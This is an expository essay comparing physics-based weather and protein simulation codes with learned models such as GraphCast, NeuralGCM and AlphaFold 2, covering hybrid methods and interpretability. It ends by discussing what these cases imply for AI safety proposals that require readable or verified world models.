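One day ahead, the hybrid NeuralGCM's error is 13% higher than GenCast's, but from day three the hybrid and the learned models are nearly level. U-Cast is a fairer comparison, because GenCast has a much finer grid. U-Cast works at 1.5°, about as coarse as NeuralGCM, and uses a standard image-processing network with no equations of motion. It trained in about 12 days of GPU time, compared with 1,280 days of chip time for NeuralGCM, though U-Cast's chips were much more powerful. For ordinary forecasts, keeping the equations doesn't seem to have improved accuracy or reduced the computation needed for training. It may have improved stability, since U-Cast's forecasts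 become unstable after about 20 days, while many NeuralGCM runs last for simulated decades.

Training through the solver also lets Google train on quantities the core doesn't step forward itself. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (*Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, 2026) trained a version with a 2.8° grid on satellite estimates of rainfall, and it beat ENS at forecasting rain. The preprint, *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), reports that it did so on all 15 forecast days, and also when scored against a second rainfall dataset, but that its forecasts of other variables were worse than ENS's. On extreme heat, Wessel and colleagues found that NeuralGCM beat ENS at most temperature thresholds, but its lead on record heat was not statistically significant.

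### NeuralGCM in a warmer climate

The laws of motion don't change when the ocean warms, but the evidence that the retained equations help most in conditions outside the training data is mixed. NeuralGCM's 2023 preprint, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, describes 37 simulations meant to last 40 years, with sea temperatures taken from the historical record. Twenty-two reached the end without becoming unstable, and all 22 tracked the observed warming. The model also reproduced some of the changes that climate scientists expect when the sea was 1 or 2 °C warmer than in the record, but not when it was 4 °C warmer.

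*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of NeuralGCM with six purely learned models, nearly all trained on ERA5 up to 2014. NeuralGCM and three of the learned models captured the faster warming of 2015–2024 well, although one of those three had trained on part of that period. The other three learned models captured it less well. When Henn and colleagues raised the sea temperature by 2 and 4 °C, the models' predictions diverged from one another.

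The core's equations still hold in a warmer climate, but the network is likely to be less reliable because it has to estimate the effects of clouds and radiation for columns of air warmer and moister than any in its training data.

### Physics forecasts steered by a learned model

Another kind of hybrid uses the physics code for small scales and a learned model for large ones. Canada's weather service steered its physics code towards GraphCast's forecasts and gained up to 34 hours of lead time. ECMWF then steered single IFS forecasts towards AIFS. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a 50-member ensemble.

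*Spectral nudging* adds one term to the IFS equations for temperature and for the spin of the wind:

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t} = \dots - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\big(X_{\text{IFS}} - X_{\text{AIFS}}\big)$$

The dots stand for everything the IFS already computes, and $\tau$ is 12 hours. The new term pulls the IFS toward the AIFS forecast at a rate proportional to the gap between them, as in Newton's law of cooling. Each 450-second step closes about 1% of the gap. The term acts only on patterns more than about 2,000 km long and only below the stratosphere, where AIFS forecasts better, and it builds to full strength over the first 12 hours. Smaller features still evolve according to the physics code. Each IFS ensemble member is pulled toward its own AIFS member, so the ensemble keeps its spread.

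ECMWF tested this on 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026. The table compares the steered ensemble and the purely learned AIFS ENS with the ordinary IFS ensemble.

| | Steered ensemble | AIFS ENS |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and temperature aloft | Up to two days of lead time gained in the tropics, about half a day elsewhere | About the same gains |
| Tropical cyclone tracks | 12–24 hours gained | 12–36 hours gained |
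| Strongest cyclone winds | 10–15 knots too weak, as in the IFS | 23–30 knots too weak |
| Wind near the ground | Slightly better than the IFS | Much worse than the IFS |
| Temperature near the ground | Slightly better than the IFS | Much better than the IFS |

The steered ensemble thus gets most of the learned model's skill at large scales but doesn't share its fault of forecasting hurricanes that are too weak. Large-scale winds carry a cyclone along, so better forecasts of those winds improve the forecast of its track. The forecast of its strength still benefits from the finer grid of the IFS.

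Forecasts of surface temperature and wind improved by up to 15% when scored against ECMWF's analysis, but typically by 1–3% when scored against weather stations, a gain similar to that from the latest IFS upgrade. Steering adds about 9% to the computing needed for the physics ensemble, and running AIFS adds a small amount more.

### NOAA's mixed ensemble

NOAA's hybrid, HGEFS, combines 31 finished forecasts from the physics ensemble, GEFS, with 31 from the learned ensemble, AIGEFS. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the combined ensemble forecasts ten days ahead and consistently outperforms both GEFS and AIGEFS. Wang and colleagues report that this holds for all major variables, including temperature and wind near the ground. HGEFS also improves forecasts of hurricane tracks, but it forecasts hurricane strength less accurately than GEFS alone.

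Pooling helps because the two halves make partly different mistakes. If their average forecasts have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and the correlation between those errors is $\rho$, the average of the two has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the pooled error is 5% lower than that of either half. Some of HGEFS's gain also comes from having more members. In a well-calibrated ensemble of $M$ members, the expected CRPS is proportional to $1 + 1/M$, so going from 31 to 62 members would lower it by about 1.6% even if all came from the same model.

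### Guiding a folding simulation with learned contacts

Nassar, Brini and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Protein Folding Molecular Dynamics Using Inter-Residue Distances from Machine Learning Servers*, used a network to help search for a protein's folded structure. Their method, ML x MELD x MD, keeps the force field and Newton's laws but adds the network's hints about which residues touch.

The hints come from trRosetta, a network that predicts distances between residues. If trRosetta gives two residues at least a 50% chance of being within 8 Å of each other, the program connects them with a spring that pulls only when they are too far apart. Some of these predictions are wrong, so at any moment the program switches on only the least-stretched 80% of the springs. It applies this rule separately to contacts between residues that are close together in the chain and those that are far apart.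 Otherwise it would mostly satisfy the easy local contacts, which do little to narrow the search. About 30 copies of the simulation run at different temperatures and swap temperatures, as in UNRES, and the program returns the most common shape in the cold copies.

Nassar and colleagues estimated how the simulated time needed to fold a protein grows with its number of residues, $N$:

$$t_{\text{plain}} \approx 0.5\,e^{0.168N}, \qquad t_{\text{guided}} \approx 8\,e^{0.023N}$$

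Going from 50 to 100 residues multiplies the time by $e^{8.4}$, or about 4,400, for plain molecular dynamics and by $e^{1.15}$, or about 3, with guidance from the springs. For a protein of 150 residues, the formulas imply a speed-up of about 100 million times. This is an extrapolation, because plain simulations have mostly folded proteins of fewer than 100 residues.

In CASP14, the group submitted predictions for 33 targets. For 16 of them, the true structures met the method's assumptions, including that at least 80% of the predicted contacts were right. The method predicted 13 of these 16 structures to within 4.5 Å, and ten of those had 115–250 residues, far more than the proteins folded on Anton. The 16 targets could be identified only after the true structures were known, so 13 out of 16 is not the success rate a user should expect.

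Nassar and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the force field ranks the native structure as the most stable. But the springs add almost no energy to shapes that satisfy the contacts and penalise those that don't, so the learned contacts help with the ranking as well as the search. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that several purely learned methods are generally more accurate across a larger set of proteins.

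### Refinement, learned force fields and BioEmu

Simulation can also refine a structure that a network has predicted. Lim Heo, Giacomo Janson and Michael Feig did this in CASP14's refinement test, running molecular dynamics at 360 K while loosely tying the protein to its starting model. They improved most of the models they were given, including many from learned programs, but often made AlphaFold 2's worse. A slightly inaccurate force field would have this effect, because it pulls models towards a shape that is only roughly right, which improves a rough model but worsens a nearly perfect one. Heo and colleagues also pointed to neighbouring proteins that the simulations had left out.

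A *learned force field* replaces the energy formula itself. The program still moves atoms by Newton's laws, but a network trained on quantum calculations supplies the forces. Microsoft Research's AI2BMD, published in *Nature* in 2024, divides a protein into small units of 21 kinds, predicts their energies and combines them. The resulting energies are close to those of the quantum method it learned from, and it computes them in a tiny fraction of the computing time. But it is much slower than an ordinary force field. Its simulations covered several hundred nanoseconds, while Anton's longest runs were thousands of times longer. Learned force fields therefore reduce energy errors but make the search harder. In 2025 Nicholas Charron, Cecilia Clementi and colleagues addressed this by training a network on all-atom simulations to supply forces for a simplified chain, a learned counterpart to UNRES.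 Their model runs orders of magnitude faster than all-atom simulation.

BioEmu, which Microsoft Research published in *Science* in 2025, makes predictions without running a simulation. It is a diffusion model that samples a protein's shapes about as often as the protein would adopt them. Its training data included known structures, measured stabilities, and more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, which would take about 55 years to simulate at ten microseconds a day. It generates thousands of shapes an hour on one GPU, and its relative free energies are accurate to about 1 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of how often a protein adopts two shapes by a factor of about five. BioEmu is an emulator in nearly the strict sense, so it can inherit errors from the force fields behind its training data, although the measured stabilities correct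 some of them.

### Which replacement helped most

In weather forecasting, much of the physics codes' shortfall in accuracy seems to come from their parametrisations. NeuralGCM solves nearly the same large-scale equations as the IFS on a far coarser grid, but it replaces the parametrisations with a network, which is enough to match GenCast from day three. The parametrisations, with their tuned constants, are also the least readable part of the IFS, so it may be possible to keep the more readable equations with little loss of accuracy. However, the comparison with the IFS doesn't isolate the effect of the parametrisations, because NeuralGCM's network can also learn to correct errors caused by its coarse grid. Steering gives similar gains aloft while keeping ECMWF's parametrisations, but it takes the large-scale forecast from a network.

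In the protein hybrids, the learned contacts helped most because they made it feasible to search for the shapes of ordinary-sized proteins. None of these hybrids shows that a physical energy function can match AlphaFold 2 at predicting structures.

### What a person can still check

NeuralGCM's physics core makes it possible to check the model's water budget. The core moves water vapour by known equations, so one can calculate how much the winds brought into a column of air. If they brought in 15 mm in a day and the water stored in the column rose by 3 mm, rain must have exceeded evaporation by 12 mm. Kochkov and colleagues used this kind of budget to compare the model with ERA5, and found a realistic pattern overall but too little extreme rain in the tropics. The original version doesn't give separate amounts for rain and evaporation, because the network outputs only their combined effect.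 No one can tell from the network's parameters why the model produced a cloud.

When ECMWF steers the IFS toward an AIFS forecast, a person can map the added term to see where AIFS changed the IFS forecast, but not why AIFS predicted something different. ECMWF can also switch the term off. The term adds or removes heat without a physical source, so the energy budget no longer closes exactly. With HGEFS, forecasters can compare the physics-based and learned halves of the ensemble, and a storm that appears in only one is a reason for caution.

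The protein hybrids differ more in how people can check their results. With ML x MELD x MD, a user can list the predicted contacts that the final structure breaks and split the structure's energy into terms. A learned force field has no such terms, but a chemist can check its energy for any small fragment with a new quantum calculation. BioEmu allows neither kind of check, so users have to test its output against simulations or experiments.

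The learned part of a program can also be an equation that people can read, rather than a neural network. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the climate model ICON-A for which researchers used machine learning to find such an equation for a small-scale process. The equation brought the simulated process closer to observations, but only after the researchers had retuned it together with the model's existing parametrisations.

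## How readable the simulation codes are, and what can be read in the learned models

A person who reads a program may want four different things from it. Newton's law of cooling provides all of them:

- to know what each variable stands for ($T$ is the temperature of the drink);
- to know why each line is there (a larger temperature difference drives a faster flow of heat);
- to trace an error to its cause (predictions that start too warm and end too cold point to the constant $k$);
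- to predict how the program will behave in new conditions (an insulated flask calls for a lower $k$).

Larger programs often provide only some of these. Every weather variable in the IFS has a name, for example, but ECMWF's own staff find the code hard to understand.

### What the variables stand for

The IFS takes 48 time steps to forecast six hours of weather, and a person can stop the run after any of them and print a map of temperature or wind. GraphCast covers the same six hours in one step. Its inputs and outputs are also quantities that people defined, so anyone can check its forecasts as easily as those of the IFS. Between input and output, however, GraphCast uses about 21 million numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, 512 for each node of its mesh. It updates them in 16 rounds.

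Molecular dynamics and AlphaFold 2 both output the positions of atoms. Inside AlphaFold 2, the pair representation holds a list of 128 numbers for each pair of residues. A person can tell which pair a list belongs to, but not what its numbers represent.

Looking at the numbers one at a time rarely helps, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast. For the list $v$ at one node, it gives

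$$v \approx b + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} \alpha_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{with at most 32 of the } \alpha_k \text{ not zero}$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, $\alpha_k$ is how strongly that pattern is present at the node, and $b$ is a constant. Training finds the patterns that reproduce GraphCast's lists most closely. Because only 32 patterns can be active at once, each tends to specialise. The patterns have no labels, so a person has to work out what each one represents by comparing where and when it is active with known weather.

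### Cyclones and sea ice inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette trained their autoencoders on 40 years of GraphCast's internal lists, taken from the eighth of the 16 rounds. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. They measured this match with the F1 score, which is twice the number of nodes shared by the feature and the cyclones, divided by the sum of their node counts. For example, if a cyclone covered 20 nodes and the feature was active at 30, with 12 nodes in both, F1 would be 24/50, or 0.48. The cyclone feature scored 0.48 on data from 2019–2021, while the best of the 512 numbers in GraphCast's own lists scored 0.01.

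The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, where one of the original numbers already scored 0.30. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a nearly stationary weather pattern stops others from moving through.

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no sea-ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that this is only a correlation. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, so a feature that responded to some other seasonal change could also match it. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters. The features it found also had daily and yearly cycles, but mostly marked regions of the globe instead of weather. A seasonal cycle in a feature is therefore poor evidence that GraphCast has learned anything. Some features of the trained GraphCast reflected the layout of its mesh.

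To find out whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it during forecasts of Hurricane Ida in 2021. At every six-hour step they multiplied the feature's strength by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher factors gave stronger winds and a lower central pressure, lower factors gave a weaker storm, and the path stayed roughly the same. They then checked the altered storms against physical laws, including the balance of forces around the eye:

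$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the speed of the wind circling it, and $f$ is the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, the forecast winds matched those calculated from the pressure. The largest increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

This is good evidence that the feature affects how strong a storm GraphCast forecasts. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast has a physical concept of a hurricane because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, the model's later rounds may have corrected the disruption.

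The features also depend on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same round of GraphCast, each starting from different random numbers. The best cyclone feature in each scored between 0.35 and 0.51, and in one autoencoder it barely beat the next best. In all five, information about a storm's position was spread over a small group of features and information about its strength over hundreds, but the individual features did not recur. The label "cyclone feature" therefore describes part of one autoencoder, which may not correspond to a distinct part of GraphCast.

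### What each round contributes

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, studied GraphCast's intermediate results without an autoencoder. GraphCast's decoder normally turns the result of the last round into a forecast, but they also used it to turn the result of every earlier round into a weather map. They first had to apply a simple linear conversion for each round, because the same position in a list of numbers can represent different things in different rounds.

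The maps improved with each round. Early rounds made broad corrections and later ones added detail. In one forecast for Europe and the North Atlantic, the first rounds moved the 500 hPa surface by up to about 30 metres and the last by about 4 metres. Wind and pressure were in realistic balance at large scales from the start, but only gradually became so at small scales. Two models with quite different designs, Microsoft's Aurora and the smaller ArchesWeather, also worked from large scales to small.

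GraphCast's rounds therefore revise a single forecast instead of advancing it through time, as the steps of the IFS do. Liu and colleagues found that by the later rounds, the leading cyclone features matched the storm's position six hours ahead better than its current position.

Researchers can now say roughly what each round of GraphCast adds, but not the rule it uses to do so. MacMillan and Ouellette studied only the mesh nodes. The 327,660 connections between nodes have their own lists, which contain eight times as many numbers in total. These studies also do not trace how GraphCast computes the cyclone feature from its inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather models.

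### Features in protein networks

Researchers have labelled far more features in protein models than in weather models, because biologists had already annotated many proteins. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, the protein language model behind the first ESMFold. The autoencoders expanded the 320 numbers that ESM-2 holds for each residue into 10,240 features. Thousands of these were interpretable, including some for binding sites and common structural motifs.

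*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a much larger protein language model. AI agents running on GPT-5 described each of its 16,384 features, assigning 2,984 to binding other molecules and 1,189 to catalysis. Describing every feature doesn't explain the network. Each description is a hypothesis about when a feature is active, and someone still has to test it on other proteins.

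Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, did test their features, which came from the co-folding model Boltz-2. They chose the best-matching feature for each kind of annotation in UniProt, a public protein database, using one set of proteins, and scored it on another. A feature for disulfide bonds, the sulphur bridges that Anfinsen's group broke, had an F1 of 0.79. Of the annotated concepts, 29% had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when the test counted individual residues, and 53% did when it measured recall over whole complexes.

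The features that best predicted Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength were mostly active on the ligand, but Migliorini and colleagues had too few ligand annotations to say what these features represent. An explanation would be most useful here because other co-folding models, including Boltz-1, kept placing ligands in binding sites that could no longer hold them.

### Why each line is there

ECMWF and its French partners held the first meeting about the code for the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) in October 1988. According to ECMWF's *Code and configuration*, the version in use in December 2012 had about 1.3 million lines in 5,200 files, and a version without data assimilation had about 0.5 million lines. ECMWF's *How did the Integrated Forecasting System get its name?* reports that the total had passed 2 million by 2018. Reading that much code at 1,000 lines per working day would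 take about nine years.

Many lines in such codes have nothing to do with the weather. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) examines the 2,728 lines of the German model ICON that solve the equations of motion. Fewer than half of them describe the calculation, and most of the others adapt it to particular kinds of computer chip. Removing those leaves about 1,400 lines, which a specialist could read in a few days.

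Hundreds of people have worked on the IFS over several decades, mainly to improve the forecasts. ECMWF itself describes the resulting code as hard to understand and test, easy to break, and larger than it needs to be (Sleigh, Bennet and colleagues, 2025, *Modernisation of the Integrated Forecasting System*). ECMWF has started a five-year project, FORGE, to divide the code by 2029 into parts that can be tested separately.

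Some lines in the simulation codes are patches with no physical law behind them. From 1998, ECMWF represented uncertainty in its ensemble by randomly changing the combined effect of the parametrisations. These changes could create or destroy water and energy, so ECMWF added a correction that restored the global totals. ECMWF acknowledged in slides that the correction implied a transport through the atmosphere with no physical basis.

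ECMWF planned to replace the scheme in November 2024, as Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*. The new scheme varies individual quantities inside the parametrisations, 20 of them in an earlier description. That is a rough guide to how many uncertain numbers the code contains, but ECMWF chose them from a longer list, so the code probably has more tuned constants.

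*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) discusses how modellers set such constants by tuning, which means adjusting uncertain parameters until the whole model agrees with chosen observations. It argues that modellers should document tuning better, and suggests that many don't because they see it as engineering rather than science, or fear it would give arguments to people who dispute climate projections.

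Even models with better formulas need tuning. *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models* (Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, 2017) explains that a climate model must get the planet's energy balance right to within about 1 watt per square metre to give a good global temperature. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, so the model must be accurate to about 0.4%, and no cloud scheme comes close to that without tuning. A constant may therefore have its value partly because it offsets an error elsewhere in the model. Ten-day weather forecasts are less sensitive to small errors in the energy balance, but ECMWF also tunes constants such as the rate at which cloud water turns into rain.

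Each parameter in a learned model has its value because that value helped to lower the training loss. People can give specific reasons for features of the network's design, such as the long connections in GraphCast's mesh, and the code that defines the network is fairly short. But GraphCast's forecasts depend on 36.7 million parameters that nobody chose individually.

### Tracing an error to its cause

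Philosophers disagree about how well anyone can understand a large physics code. In 2009 Paul Humphreys defined a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. By this definition, every large simulation is opaque, because nobody can follow billions of operations.

In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand which parts of a complex climate model cause its successes and failures. The parts interact continuously during a run, and modellers develop each new part to work with the existing ones. Modellers also add patches that improve the model as it stands, and later parts come to depend on these patches. In *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), Lenhard added that tuning and patching are to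 some extent unavoidable in complex simulations.

Errors can therefore cancel out. Suppose a model's clouds reflect 5 watts per square metre too much sunlight and its land surface absorbs 5 too much. The total is right, but if someone corrects only the clouds, it becomes wrong by 5 and the new cloud scheme seems to be at fault. ECMWF may have seen this when better assumptions about airborne particles improved its tropical forecasts but increased errors 20 km up.

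In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) replies that scientists regularly trace such errors. When a climate model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research became too warm with new emissions data, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations. They traced the problem mainly to the cloud scheme, in which clouds depend on particles in the air. In another case, four models simulated the spraying of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and one gave a different result for ozone. That model left out the chemical reactions on the surfaces of the resulting particles.

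An older case is more convincing because the researchers tested their diagnosis. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues found that several of 15 climate models implied a flow of ocean heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the models' clouds were the cause. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the implied flow was in the right direction.

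O'Loughlin also points out that Lenhard and Winsberg's examples compare dozens of models built by different teams. Such comparisons can fail to trace an error because the models differ in too many ways at once, even if each team understands its own model. This is a good reply to the claim that tracing errors is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can say exactly how much each part of a model contributes to an error. O'Loughlin doubts that Lenhard and Winsberg have made clear what that would require.

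Errors in weather codes are probably easier to trace, because forecasters can compare each run with the actual weather within days. ECMWF, for example, found that its convection scheme wrongly kept showers near the coast.

Conservation laws provide another check. In tests of its ensemble schemes, ECMWF adds up the changes in water and heat at every time step and checks for any amount the budget can't account for. People can also test parts of a code without understanding every line. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how an AI agent, directed by experts, translated 74,000 lines of ocean code from Fortran into C and then C++. The most dangerous mistakes were physics errors that triggered no warning. Tests at several levels caught and located them. Over five simulated years, the average sea surface temperature in the C version differed from the original's by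 only 0.006 °C.

People can also trace errors in learned models, but usually to the training or design rather than to a particular parameter. Subich and colleagues traced much of the blur in many of GraphCast's forecasts to its training loss. But if GraphCast misses one storm, nobody can yet identify the part of the network responsible, whereas ECMWF can rerun the IFS with a single scheme changed.

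### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Someone reading a physics code can tell in advance which parts will still hold in new conditions. The laws of motion will still hold, but a constant tuned to today's clouds may not. Researchers mostly have to run experiments to find out what a learned model will still get right.

Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) by adding a local disturbance to an average state of the atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day. Nothing in Pangu-Weather's training prevents a local change from affecting the whole globe at once, and they expected this to happen.

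| Disturbance | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|
| Steady heating in the tropics | The pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts |
| A disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific | Realistic storms with fronts |
| A change in pressure with no matching wind | Wind and pressure came into balance over about six hours |
| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane if the low was deep enough, and none if the air started with no moisture |

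Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model encodes realistic physics for these experiments. The last result is especially informative because hurricanes get their energy from water vapour, and the training data contains no examples of completely dry air over a tropical ocean.

In other tests, very small disturbances grew much more slowly in learned weather models than in physics codes, so a realistic response to a large disturbance doesn't guarantee a realistic response to a tiny one. A meteorologist could have predicted roughly how a physics code would respond in all four of Hakim and Masanam's experiments, because the equations imply it, but two specialists made a reasonable prediction about Pangu-Weather that turned out to be wrong.

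## What the two cases imply for requiring readable world models in AI

People wrote the weather and protein codes to make good predictions, and any readability the codes have is a by-product. Several AI safety proposals would require readability or formal proof, so that people could check the consequences of an AI system's actions before it takes them. The proposals differ in which parts must be readable and in how much capability their proponents expect to lose.

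### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires rejecting sequences that could help make a pathogen. The AI system checks whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit.

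The system that proposes actions can be an opaque network, because the verifier checks its proposals. The world model should ideally be understandable, since people have to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data, such as GraphCast, would be at Level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are at Level 4.

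Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of the world model as code, and they name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges. They accept that there may sometimes be "a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy", especially for human behaviour. Their remedy is *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists everything a person might do without estimating how likely each action is, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case.

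The guarantee also depends on how often the world model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

A system that acts once an hour for a year takes $n = 8{,}760$ actions. With an error rate of one in a million per action, it has at least a 99.1% chance of making no errors that year. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, that lower bound falls to about 42%.

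### Verified code in place of networks

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful neural networks generally not be deployed. The networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, which AI would then turn into *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Secure hardware would run only code with such a proof.

In this scheme people have to understand the specification and trust the proof-checking program, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python, but they don't have to read the code. Tegmark grants in his short talk *Provably Safe AI* that both the code and the proof may be too long to read. The scheme therefore offers a guarantee but not necessarily a readable program.

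Tegmark and Omohundro write that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit" from replacing a trained network with ordinary software. They argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. This must be true in a trivial sense, because anyone could rewrite GraphCast as ordinary code with a list of 36.7 million constants and get the same forecasts, but that code would be no easier to understand or verify. The claim matters only if the network's knowledge can also be written in a much better organised form, and nobody has yet extracted one from GraphCast or AlphaFold 2. The weather and protein codes can't settle this, because people wrote them from theory instead of extracting them from a network. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their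 knowledge as code.

### Plain code and symbolic world models

Another idea is to build the whole AI system as plain code. Language models would propose changes to the program, and people and other models would review and test each change, as software teams already do. The chess program Stockfish is an encouraging precedent, because it was far stronger than any human before it used a neural network. But it became much stronger in 2020, when its developers added a small network to evaluate positions. Proponents of plain code acknowledge that nobody knows whether it could match networks at Go or image recognition.

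The 2025 forum post *Research Agenda* proposes a world model with no agent attached, written in a symbolic language such as Python. It sets a modest standard of readability, under which interpreting the model should be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Any learning method could produce the model, as long as the output is symbolic.

The post argues that making a world model readable would probably take little extra effort. One reason it gives is that people already break the world down into parts small enough to think about, such as cells, organs and bodies. Another is that the shortest complete description of the world would have a readable structure, because a description containing an opaque network would have to list every parameter.

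Weather data cast doubt on the argument from length. Weather records can be stored compactly as a forecasting program plus corrections to its forecasts, since smaller errors need shorter corrections. GraphCast's parameters take up about 590 million bits at 16 bits each, and its training period contains about 13 trillion numbers. If its errors were 10% smaller than a readable program's, it would save up to $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15, bits per number, which is about 2 trillion bits in total. The real saving would be much smaller because neighbouring values are so similar, but even a thousandth of those 2 trillion bits would exceed the size of the parameters. The shortest description would therefore include the network unless a readable program was nearly as accurate, and it is disputed whether such a program exists.

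### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes the system. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the two general methods are search and learning.

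Weather forecasting fits this pattern only in part, because physics codes also benefited from faster computers and were still improving when learned models overtook them. Protein structure prediction fits it a little better. AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of built-in geometry, and DeepMind removed some of it in AlphaFold 3 with little effect on predictions for single protein chains.

Sutton objects to building in what people have already discovered. That objection does not apply to a world model that an AI system discovers for itself and then writes out as code. But Sutton also holds that the outside world is endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about it. If the world is that complex, an accurate symbolic world model might be possible but far too large for anyone to read.

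### An argument from weather and proteins

The weather and protein results suggest a more specific argument against requiring readable world models:

1. In weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, which both have good theory, readable code is less accurate than the best learned models.
2. Most of what an advanced AI system would have to predict, such as how people and markets behave, has worse theory.
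3. Therefore, requiring readable world models would cost more accuracy in most other areas than it does in these two.

The argument also depends on the assumptions that the simulation codes lost because they were readable and that worse theory makes the loss larger.

### What else differed between the codes and the networks

The learned models had several advantages unrelated to being unreadable. AlphaFold 2 used alignments of related sequences, which the basic version of UNRES lacked, and giving UNRES templates closed almost half of its gap with AlphaFold 2. This isn't a clean comparison, because some of the templates came from learned programs. In weather forecasting, DeepMind trained and scored GraphCast on squared error, which ECMWF does not design HRES to minimise. Fitting four numbers to past data closed most of the physics ensemble's gap with GenCast on temperature.

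A fairer test would fit a readable formula and a network to the same data. Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, did this for the process in which cloud droplets collide and merge into rain. The reference was a detailed simulation that follows representative droplets, with 719 sets of starting conditions for fitting and 100 for testing. The simplest of the four published formulas, from 1969, sets the rate at which cloud water starts to become rain at

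$$k \times \max(0,\; L - a)$$

where $L$ is the amount of cloud water, $a$ is a threshold and $k$ is a rate. Refitting lowered $k$ to about a fifteenth of its published value and raised $a$ from 0.5 to 0.91 grams per cubic metre. In a cloud with one gram per cubic metre, rain then starts to form about 85 times more slowly. Anyone can see what the fitting changed, although theory doesn't supply the new values.

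| Formula | Constants refitted | Test error, published constants | Test error, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler (1969) | 4 | 3.99 | 0.78 |
| Berry and Reinhardt (1974) | 3 | 2.30 | 0.74 |
| Khairoutdinov and Kogan (2000) | 6 | 6.02 | 0.63 |
| Seifert and Beheng (2001) | 8 | 1.46 | 0.27 |

Once Lamb refitted the published formulas, the networks' advantage over them often shrank or disappeared, and the formulas needed much less computing. A network called SuperdropNet was still best at predicting when rain would begin. Lamb's copy of SuperdropNet was less accurate than the original, so the test may understate what networks can do. The test also covers only one process, described by four numbers, while a network that replaces a whole weather code can correct errors that arise between processes.

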